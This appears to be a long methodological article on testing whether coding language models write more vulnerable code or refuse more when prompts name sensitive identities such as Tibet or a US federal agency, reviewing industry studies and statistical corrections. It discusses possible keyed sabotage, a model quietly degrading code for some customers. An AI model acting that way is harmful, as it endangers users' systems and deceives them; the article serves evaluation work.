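Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests on 100 medical cases, one for each combination of three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. After they corrected for the number of tests, five were significant, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. None of the gender edits changed the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

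In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise could explain. In 12 of those 14, however, the edit's effect did not significantly exceed the paraphrase's on any measure, so comparing the edits only with repeated draws would have given a very different impression.

Some effects remain after comparison with paraphrases. The researchers gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. The models were usually so confident that few answers flipped, and for the larger model the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases.

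The negative results are less conclusive than they look. A hundred cases is a small sample, and paraphrases sometimes change the meaning slightly, which makes an effect of identity harder to detect. On the 919 medical questions, the larger DeepSeek-R1 model did change its answers more often for gender swaps (7.4%) than for paraphrases (6.0%), with a p-value of 0.038.

Flip rates and divergences also ignore direction, which matters for code. Suppose a paraphrase flips 14% of a model's answers, half from secure to vulnerable and half the other way, so the overall rate of vulnerable code stays the same. If an identity phrase also flips 14%, but always towards vulnerable code, the rate rises by 14 percentage points. Comparing flip rates would miss this difference. Yang and colleagues recommend a regression when the tester expects an effect in a particular direction, as they did with the biographies.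 They also point out that the divergence makes little sense for long free-form answers such as programs.

### Placebo prompts as the null distribution

For insecure code, a tester can keep the logic of the method and replace d with the signed change in the rate of vulnerable code. It also helps to use many placebo phrases instead of one. The spread of their differences from the baseline shows how much phrases of that kind move the rate when no identity is involved. The tester then checks where the Tibet phrase's difference falls in that spread.

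The statistician Bradley Efron uses the term "empirical null" for a null distribution estimated from data, and "theoretical null" for one given by a textbook formula. He developed the idea of an empirical null for studies that test thousands of genes at once, where the results for most genes were sometimes more spread out than theory predicted. He assumed that most genes had no effect and estimated the null from the bulk of the results.

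For an invented example, suppose a tester runs 19 placebo phrases on CrowdStrike's 50 tasks with five draws each. They change the rate of vulnerable code by these amounts, in percentage points:

−8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10

The placebos average +1, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The Tibet phrase, at +8.2, is 1.4 standard deviations above that average. On a bell curve, about 15% of results lie at least that far from the average in either direction. The crude calculation gave the same result a p-value of 0.03 because it allowed for chance but not for wording. If the placebos had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the Tibet phrase would be 3.6 standard deviations above their average, and wording would be a poor explanation.

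A tester who doesn't want to assume the results follow a bell curve can rank them instead. Tibet's increase is the third largest of the 20, which gives a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15, counting increases only. With 19 placebos the p-value can't fall below 1/20, so strong evidence requires many more placebos.

Collecting more draws alone doesn't make this test significant. If ρ is 0.6, as assumed earlier, sampling noise in each wording's rate on these 50 tasks is about 1.6 points. Removing that noise would only reduce the spread among the placebos from 5.0 to 4.8 points. Adding tasks would reduce the spread if a phrase raises the rate on some tasks and lowers it on others, but any average effect of the phrase would remain.

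CrowdStrike could apply Efron's version to its existing results by plotting the changes for all 120 altered wordings and checking whether Tibet stands apart from most of the others. This version assumes that most of the wordings have no effect, which is doubtful here because many of them are politically sensitive. Placebos chosen in advance avoid that problem if they match the identity phrases in length, position and kind of content, and if the same number of answers is collected for each phrase.

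In a related measure, Fang and colleagues subtract the average placebo effect from the effect of each personal detail and divide by the placebo's standard deviation. The resulting effect size is comparable across models with different amounts of noise.

### SecDrift's industry prompts

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran combined several of these controls in *SecDrift*. They gave seven models nine Python tasks, one for each of nine types of vulnerability, and collected five answers to each prompt, for 315 baseline answers. They then wrote two more versions of each task for each of eight industries, including nuclear power, healthcare and banking. The matched version replaced generic terms with the industry's own, such as "patient database" for "database", and kept everything else word for word. The full industry version described a realistic job in that industry. The matched and full industry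 versions each produced 2,520 answers, for a total of 5,355 including the baseline.

An OpenAI model returned nothing, and DeepSeek R1 wrote code for only 43% of its prompts, so 4,152 programs remained. Two automatic code scanners checked the programs for flaws, and human reviewers later found some that the scanners had missed. As a control, the researchers also wrote prompts for e-commerce and online education, which are not critical infrastructure, and collected 486 programs from those.

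| Prompt | Programs | Flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 235 | 14.0% |
| Matched (terms only) | 1,958 | 13.2% |
| Full industry prompt | 1,959 | 11.4% |
| Placebo industries | 486 | 10.5% |

The gap between 14.0% and 11.4% was not significant, as the first section reported. The matched prompts give the cleanest comparison because they keep the baseline's function signature and worked example, and they differ from the baseline by only 0.8 points (p = 0.76). The prompts for placebo industries, like those for critical ones, lacked the signature and example, and the two groups had nearly the same rate (p = 0.63). So if the full prompts do make code slightly safer, the reason is something they all share, not the importance of the industry. None of the eight industries differed significantly from the baseline, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

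Almost the whole gap came from two types of vulnerability, insecure deserialisation and path traversal. The scanners flagged insecure deserialisation, in which a program loads saved data in a way that can run an attacker's code, in 100% of the baseline programs for that task and 88.3% of the industry ones. A rate of 100% can only fall, so some of that drop might have appeared with any change of prompt. Path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, fell from 16% to 1.4%, but the baseline figure is just 4 programs out of 25. Command injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run system commands, rose from 16% to 19.5%. The scanners flagged nothing for the other six types in either condition. Without deserialisation and path traversal, the rates are 2.2% at baseline and 2.5% for the industry prompts.

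But when the researchers compared answers within each type of vulnerability, the difference between the full prompts and the baseline was significant (p = 0.044 in a permutation test). A regression that allowed for differences between tasks and models estimated the odds of a flagged program at 0.38 times the baseline odds. This difference didn't show in the pooled comparison because the tasks vary so much.

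But the industry prompts had also changed the two tasks that produced the effect. The path traversal task was given a fixed base folder, which removed one of the function's two inputs, and the deserialisation task asked for several file formats instead of one. Either change could make the code safer, whatever industry the prompt named. In the matched prompts, which kept the tasks unchanged, the same regression showed no clear effect.

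*SecDrift* is good evidence against large effects of naming an industry, but it could easily have missed moderate ones. With about 240 programs per industry, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and CrowdStrike's Tibet effect was 8.2 points. Its industries are also not politically sensitive in China, so it provides little evidence about the effects of naming Tibet or Falun Gong.

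### Booz Allen's US government user

Booz Allen ran its test in May 2026 on Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The eight coding tasks were four new programs, three changes to existing programs and one security audit. The system prompt was CrowdStrike's base prompt, followed by one of 26 endings or by nothing, for a total of 27 triggers. The endings included a US federal agency, a US bank, a Chinese government agency, a financial institution in Tibet and an Islamic State organisation. The four neutral endings were a football fan club's website, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant.

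The firm counts 3,389 runs in English and Chinese. It scored 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities and attributes the difference to refusals. In the main report, it gives the number of trials as more than 2,800 and does not explain the discrepancy. The published findings cover only English prompts.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
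| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

It is unclear whether the percentages cover only the admin console task, which the firm gives as its example, or an average over several.

Booz Allen gives no results for any of its four neutral identities, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder also writes worse code for a restaurant. It also gives no vulnerability results for the Chinese government agency. It publishes no confidence intervals, p-values or corrections for multiple comparisons, and doesn't report how many answers each percentage is based on. Those counts may be small, because there were only 1,016 scored answers for 2,160 combinations of five models, eight tasks, 27 triggers and two languages. Key tests had up to 15 repeats, so most of the other combinations must have had very few answers.

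The missing placebo results matter most for the smaller changes. Claude's score moved by 18% in the opposite direction, and no one suspects Anthropic of giving it a hidden loyalty to the US government. If mentioning a federal agency can easily move a score by that much, MiniMax's 20% change is unremarkable and DeepSeek's 5% means almost nothing. The claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government would then depend mainly on Qwen3-Coder. Its 130% change is hard to explain by wording alone, unless the baseline score was very low or came from only a few programs.

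The firm may also have decided when to stop testing by looking at the results. In a webinar accompanying Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a team member said that when the software finds a possible direction, it extends the test beyond the original plan "to make sure that there's statistical significance". This is a sensible way to explore, but it raises the number of false positives if the tester then counts the same answers as confirmation. A tester who checks for p < 0.05 after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

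Some of the prompts mixed identity with instructions about security. Besides the short endings, Booz Allen used five personas, mostly several sentences long. The neutral persona is described only as a senior software engineer. The American one works for a US defence contractor, must meet military security standards, undergoes rigorous review and takes pride in writing hardened code. Comparing the two would confound nationality with a request for secure code, which should favour the American persona.

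The headline figures seem to come from the short ending, which has no such request, although Booz Allen also labels them as results for a "U.S. government persona". If they did come from the long persona, Claude's improvement would be unsurprising and Qwen3-Coder's decline more striking. The Chinese persona has a better control, an engineer with nearly the same description whose code must meet American standards instead of Chinese ones, but the firm does not publish that comparison.

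The firm used Russian versions of its prompts to measure refusals, not vulnerabilities. The appendix describes 20 prompts, each with a Chinese and a Russian version, but it lists 11 Chinese prompts and 9 Russian ones. The secure messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora has no Russian counterpart, and neither does the whistleblower app for the FBI, which is the firm's example in its chart of refusal rates. Where the pairs match, they are a good control because they show whether a model refuses military work in general or only work directed at China. In the webinar, the team said the Chinese models refused the Chinese version "every time or almost every time", which is weaker than the appendix's "in all cases".

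The AI security company Hirundo ran a mirror test of vulnerabilities on Qwen3-Coder, asking it for applications for an American defence contractor and for a Chinese one. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70% of the applications for the American contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% of those for the Chinese contractor. The difference disappeared after changes to the model's parameters.

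The strength of the evidence from the 11-point gap depends on the number of applications, which the report doesn't give. The p-value would be about 0.10 with 100 independent applications for each contractor, and about 0.02 with 200. The comparison rules out an effect of defence work in general, but without a neutral contractor it can't show whether the model writes worse code for American customers or better code for Chinese ones. It offers some support for Booz Allen's result on Qwen3-Coder, though the gap is much smaller.

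### Objections to the Booz Allen test

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He considered the prompts unnatural because a real government employee is unlikely to tell a coding model that they work for the FBI. He also said such keywords may themselves change the output, and that the firm had not published enough evidence to verify its causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general.

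Booz Allen replied to Fox News that giving a model specific context is best practice in evaluations. In the webinar, the team added that ordinary developers, especially at start-ups, often mention that their code is for a federal customer. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, gave a stronger argument that such prompts are realistic. Coding agents read existing files automatically, and a licence header may name the agency that owns the code, so a user can reveal the agency without typing its name.

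That answers the complaint about unnatural prompts fairly well, but not the one about evidence, because a realistic prompt needs a placebo as much as an artificial one does. For licence headers, the placebo could be a restaurant chain's name in the same place.

Heim found the study credible and its findings unsurprising. He thought it implausible that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose and suspected that the difference in security "is probably not that large in practice".

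There is also some doubt about how the firm ran the models. Booz Allen writes that it used both online services and copies on local hardware, but a representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models only online. This affects whether the results describe the models or the services.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and warns that they describe average behaviour, not what will happen in any one answer. When asked about the root cause in the webinar, the team replied that it was hard to say. Booz Allen is less cautious in the main report, where it recommends a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure.

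The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a large US government contractor and sells AI-based security products, including one that diverts attacking AI agents away from real systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. In the webinar, it advised organisations to test their models the way it does. This interest is a reason to want the scored answers for the restaurant, the blog and the Chinese government agency, which the firm's own design called for, but it does not make the Qwen3-Coder result wrong.

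## Scoring errors, refusals and free-text answers

To calculate a rate of vulnerable code, a tester first needs a judge to score each program. CrowdStrike converted its judge's scores of 1 to 5 into a percentage of vulnerable programs, without saying which score was the cut-off. A judge that scores one condition's programs slightly more harshly will classify more of them as vulnerable, which can create a gap between two conditions even when the prompts are perfectly matched and the code is equally secure.

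### How judge errors change a rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly vulnerable programs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly secure programs that it passes. If θ is the true rate of vulnerable code, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the vulnerable programs that the judge catches, and the second counts the secure ones that it flags by mistake. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

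observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The quantity in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.85, and a true difference of 8.2 points would appear as 7.0. Equal errors therefore usually shrink a real difference but don't create a false one.

Scoring errors that differ between conditions can create a false difference in the measured rates. Suppose the true rate is 19% in both conditions, but the judge's specificity falls to 85% when it sees a sensitive name such as Tibet.

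| Share of all programs | Neutral code | Code with a sensitive name |
|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 19% | 19% |
| Vulnerable and flagged | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Secure but flagged by mistake | 4.1% | 12.2% |
| Observed rate | 21.2% | 29.3% |

The observed gap is 8.1 points, almost the same as CrowdStrike's Tibet effect, although the code is no less secure. With 250 independent answers per condition, the p-value would be about 0.04, and collecting more answers would make it smaller. A placebo such as "for a local restaurant" wouldn't expose the problem either, because we wouldn't expect the judge to grade a restaurant's code more harshly.

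### Names and labels that sway a judge

A 10-point drop in specificity is quite plausible. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, and changed only the description of the code's author. DeepSeek V3.1 flagged secure functions 16 percentage points more often when the author was a newly hired junior developer than when it was a principal security engineer. The increase was 23 points for Qwen3 Coder, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged secure functions 6 and 2 points less often for the junior developer.

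DeepSeek and Qwen also flagged more of the vulnerable functions, by about the same amount, so the label made them more likely to flag code in general but no better at finding flaws. But these functions were very hard to judge, and the models did little better than chance. Labels may have less influence on short programs with obvious flaws.

An author's stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models to rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. All four gave lower ratings when told that the author was a person from China. Ratings from DeepSeek's model dropped most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Opinions leave more room for this bias than code does, but CrowdStrike's sensitive wordings are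 also political.

Comments in the code may also sway the judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments to programs without changing what the programs did. The comment "correct code" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept faulty C++ programs about 16 points more often, and a comment describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 27 points. Those models are now old, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a test by Thornton, on 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

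Reading the judge's explanations is a poor way to detect these influences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues without mentioning the cues.

### What a check on 85 answers can exclude

In CrowdStrike's human check, the judge was 91% accurate on 85 randomly chosen answers, which means 77 correct verdicts and 8 errors. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 83% to 95%. That rules out a judge that is close to guessing, but not the biased judge in the example above, which would be 94% accurate on neutral code, 86% on code with a sensitive name, and 90% on an even mix of the two.

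CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged programs that are truly vulnerable. If that score is for the vulnerable class, eight errors imply that the annotator found between 31 and 42 vulnerable programs, or 36% to 49% of the sample, compared with DeepSeek-R1's baseline rate of 19%. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a different cut-off. Either way, it is unclear how well the 91% applies to the DeepSeek-R1 results.

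That leaves about 50 secure programs. If half of them came from sensitive prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two specificities would be about 8 points, too large to distinguish 95% from 85%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 140 secure programs per condition, or about 170 answers if 19% of the code is vulnerable. The check provides almost no information about any single wording, because 85 answers spread over 121 wordings average less than one each.

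### Blinding the judge and testing it directly

The simplest remedy is to hide the condition from the judge. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its judge saw the system prompt. Withholding the prompt isn't enough, because names carry over into the code, as in the web app that DeepSeek-R1 titled "Uyghurs Unchained". A tester can replace all such names with neutral ones and remove the comments before scoring.

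Telling the judge to ignore the name is less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues tried such instructions against misleading context, and the instructions failed. *Trusting the Tool* describes another experiment, ALIBI, in which separating the code from its comments worked better than telling the model to distrust the comments.

Human checkers also need to be blind to both the condition and the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it.

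Testers can also measure the judge's bias without human labels. They take a finished program, replace "Tibet" with "Peru" throughout, and have the judge score both versions several times. Both versions are equally secure, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from the judge. A few hundred such pairs would show whether the name changes the judge's scores enough to explain the result.

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. A static scanner, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, is generally unaffected by a customer's name. If a language model judge finds a gap between conditions and the scanner finds none, the tester has reason to suspect the language model's scoring, but the scanner may be unable to detect the flaws in question.

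### The flaws that SecDrift's scanners missed

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, and counted a program as vulnerable if either flagged it. Bandit flagged all 515 of the flagged programs and Semgrep flagged 363 of them, so Semgrep did not change the count. Counting only the programs that both flagged shrinks the gap between the baseline and the industry prompts from 2.7 to 1.1 points.

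The scanners had flagged nothing for six types of vulnerability, so the researchers drew 15 programs from each type and labelled all 90 by hand. Working separately, they agreed on 75 programs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing the other 15, they concluded that 24 of the 90 programs (26.7%) had vulnerabilities that both scanners had missed.

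Of the 24 programs whose flaws the scanners missed, 14 were among the 15 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, and 7 were among the 15 for weak cryptography. These scanners could not have detected even a large effect of any wording on cross-site scripting. The missed flaws also make the overall rate far too low. The six types account for about two-thirds of all the programs, so if the sample is typical, the true rate of vulnerable code is closer to 30% than to the 12% the scanners flagged.

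Scanners that missed more flaws in one condition than another could bias the comparison. They missed flaws in 8 of 29 baseline programs, 10 of 29 with matched terms and 6 of 32 with full industry prompts. These counts give no sign that the scanners missed more flaws with the industry prompts, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### Correcting the observed rates

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the first formula gives the true rate:

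θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and derives a confidence interval that also includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The number of human labels then becomes the main limit on precision. In one of the paper's examples, with error rates of 10% and 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points for a single rate takes about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited machine-judged answers. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

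Comparing conditions requires separate error rates for each. In the worked example, correcting each condition with its own specificity gives 19% for both. Using the average specificity of 90% for both gives 13.9% and 24.1%, which widens the false gap from 8.1 to 10.1 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

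A newer method, prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on that sample. In the biology comparison, it estimated Gemma's lead at 15 points, which is in the right direction but about three times too large. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that a version of this method is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side of a comparison, along with the difference between the two values, and weakening the claim when J is low or the difference is large.

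Correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the worked example, with 250 judged answers and 170 human-labelled ones in each condition, the margin of error on the difference grows from about 8 points to about 13. Blinding the judge takes less effort and avoids much of the problem, so it makes sense to do that first and use correction for the errors that remain.

### Refusals and broken code as missing data

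A refusal contains no code to score. CrowdStrike doesn't say how it treated refusals when it calculated DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability rates, although they made up 45% of the model's answers for Falun Gong. Counting refusals as secure lowers the rate, and a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Dropping them changes which tasks the tester is comparing, although it seems more neutral.

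Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 8% chance of vulnerable code, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, so the average is 19%. The model refuses 20% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. The code it writes comes mostly from easy tasks, so its observed rate is 14%. If it instead refuses 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, the observed rate is 24%. The Falun Gong wording would seem to lower the rate of vulnerable code by 5 points in the first case and raise it by 5 points in the second, even though the risk on each task is unchanged.

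Comparing each task with itself removes this effect when the model answers every task at least some of the time. It doesn't help with tasks the model always refuses, or if, within a task, the model tends to refuse when it would have written unusually good or bad code. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes comparing only the people who responded in an experiment as a well-known problem, and the same reasoning applies to comparing only the answers a model gives.

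A difference in refusals can itself be keyed behaviour, so testers should report it as a separate outcome. Bias-scoring tools can miss it. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tried seven such tools in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. In one of their two datasets, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and none of the tools identified this difference. One seemed to, but only because it split "can't" in two and counted "can" as a hurtful word.

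Even counting refusals requires care. In the second dataset, a search that didn't account for curly apostrophes missed 20 refusals of North Korean requests, which lowered the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

Empty and broken answers raise the same problem. In *SecDrift*, DeepSeek R1 returned nothing for 78% of the baseline prompts but only 56% of the industry prompts, so it supplied about 4% of the baseline programs and 8% of the industry ones. Since the scanners flagged only 1.8% of R1's code, that imbalance alone would lower the industry rate by a little under half a percentage point.

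Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran kept programs with syntax errors, and the scanners flagged none of them. CrowdStrike presents a program that isn't valid PHP as an example of severely flawed code. It is defensible to count broken code as secure, because it can't be attacked until someone repairs it, or as flawed, because the person who repairs the syntax may leave the flaw in place. But the tester should choose before seeing the results and apply the same rule to every condition.

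### Best-case and worst-case bounds

When nobody knows what the missing answers would have contained, a tester can calculate the rate under both extremes. If r is the share of refusals and v is the rate of vulnerable code among the remaining answers, the rate without refusals would lie between

(1 − r) × v and (1 − r) × v + r

The lower bound assumes that all the missing programs would have been secure, and the upper bound assumes that all would have been vulnerable. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses such bounds, known as Manski bounds, in a hospital study and calls them its most conservative method.

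CrowdStrike doesn't publish a vulnerability rate for the code that DeepSeek-R1 did write for Falun Gong. If that rate was 27% and the model refused 45% of requests, the rate over all requests would be 15% if none of the refused requests would have produced vulnerable code, and 60% if all of them would have. Compared with a baseline of 19% and no baseline refusals, the effect of the wording could be anything from −4 to +41 percentage points. These bounds don't include sampling error, and sampling more responses wouldn't narrow them.

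An extra assumption can put bounds on the effect. Suppose the Falun Gong wording only ever adds refusals, so that whenever the model answered for Falun Gong, it would also have answered under the baseline prompt. The fair comparison is then with the 55% of baseline answers from cases where the model would also have answered for Falun Gong. We don't know which answers those are. They could include all the vulnerable baseline programs, for a rate of 19/55 or 35%, or none of them. The effect on these answers is therefore between about −8 and +27 points. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses this method, known as Lee bounds, to account for participants who quit an experiment.

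Both methods give ranges that include zero here. More than 35% of the code written for Falun Gong would have to be vulnerable before either method could show that the wording makes code less secure. The refusals are much stronger evidence of a difference, since CrowdStrike says Western models almost always wrote the code.

### Comparing free-text answers

An essay about Taiwan has no obvious yes-or-no outcome. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed distribution-based perturbation analysis to test whether a change of prompt shifts the meaning of the answers. With 20 draws per prompt, it works as follows:

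1. Draw 20 answers to the original prompt and 20 to the changed one.
2. Run each answer through an embedding model, which converts text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists match, for all 190 pairs of original answers. Do the same for all 400 pairs of one original and one changed answer.
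4. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result, ω, is the effect size.
5. Shuffle all 40 answers, deal them into two groups of 20 and calculate ω again. Repeat this many times.
6. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If 9 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real ω, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Shuffling works because, if the change of prompt had no effect, all 40 answers would come from the same distribution and the labels would be arbitrary. The test should shuffle the answers, not the similarities. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarities. The 2025 paper drops that approach because 590 similarities calculated from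 40 answers are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical question, telling models to act as various characters. For GPT-4, the comedian and academic reviewer roles had significant effects, but none of the four medical roles did. ω was 0.32 for the comedian and 0.22 for the doctor, whose effect was not significant, so an ω of 0.2 can be noise, and a tester has to compare it with the shuffled values rather than with zero.

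The results also depend heavily on the embedding model and the distance measure. With one embedding model, none of the medical roles was significant, but with each of three others, all eight roles were, including the doctor and the nurse. Changing the distance measure in step 4 had a similar effect, with two roles significant under the Jensen–Shannon divergence and all eight under one alternative. A tester who tries several combinations and reports the most striking one can easily produce a false positive, so testers need to choose the model and measure before they see the results.

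A statistically significant difference may not matter in practice. If a prompt mentions Tibet and the model puts "Tibet" in its headings, the embeddings will shift even if nothing else changes. Replacing the names before step 2 removes the most obvious version of this problem, and running placebo prompts through the same procedure shows how large ω gets for harmless changes. With code, the test can also miss a difference that matters, because deleting a single security check may barely change the embedding of a long program.

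The method also can't show the direction of a change, such as whether an essay became more or less favourable to Beijing. Its best use is probably to find conditions worth reading closely. The tester can then write a specific question about what changed, such as whether the answer calls Taiwan part of China, and have a blinded judge score each answer on it.

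## Correcting for many comparisons

Even with well-matched prompts and a blinded judge, a tester who makes enough comparisons will find some differences that come from chance alone. With 120 wordings, no real effects and a significance threshold of 5%, the expected number of false positives is 120 × 0.05 = 6. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹²⁰ = 99.8%

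A quick check is to compare the number of significant results with the number that chance would produce. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas, such as a female person or a refugee, and asked them multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were significant, and two remained so after a correction. Chance alone would produce about 36 at the usual 5% threshold. The shortfall probably comes from their use of McNemar's test, because there may have been very few questions that a model got right under one persona and wrong under the other. With only five such questions, the exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if the model did better under the same persona on all five.

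The same researchers also asked models what salary a user with an upcoming job interview should request. Of 400 pairs of personas, 111 differed significantly, and the researchers report no correction for this experiment. Chance would account for about 20 of these, so most of the differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, or set, of tests. If this rate is 5%, 95 out of 100 such sets would contain no false positives. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences that a tester declares real. If this rate is 5%, a tester who declares 40 differences real can expect about two of them to be false.

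The family-wise error rate suits a report on whether one model harms one group, because its entire finding could be a single false positive. When a first screen picks conditions to retest on new data, the false discovery rate is suitable because a few false leads do little harm, while a strict threshold might discard a real effect.

### Four procedures

In each procedure, m is the number of tests and the target error rate is 5%.

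With the Bonferroni correction, a difference counts as real only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. Each test of a wording with no effect then has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false positive. These chances add up to at most 5%, so the chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Sture Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and also works for any relationship between the tests:

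1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, so that the threshold for the i-th is 0.05/(m − i + 1).
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare all the earlier ones real.

Holm's procedure can raise its threshold after each difference it declares real because, until the first false positive occurs, every such difference is a true one and the correction no longer has to count it. Holm's procedure never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

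Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that controls the false discovery rate instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. Declare it and all the smaller ones real, including any that missed their own thresholds.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related, which roughly means that a high result in one test never makes high results in the others less likely. Comparisons with a shared baseline meet this condition if the tester tests only for increases.

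Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's 2001 version works however the tests are related. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 120 tests that sum is about 5.4, so the procedure is much stricter.

All four procedures need valid p-values. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested ways of detecting bias against combinations of identities, using artificial data that contained no such bias. One published method ran a separate regression for each questionnaire item and applied a Bonferroni correction. It found at least one false effect in every dataset when it used the usual formula for standard errors, which assumes that every group is equally noisy, but in only 3.3% of datasets when it used a formula that lets the noise vary between groups. Treating repeated answers to the same task as independent is a similar mistake, and dividing the threshold by 120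 doesn't correct it.

### Eight p-values worked by hand

In this invented example, a tester has compared eight wordings with a baseline.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
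| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

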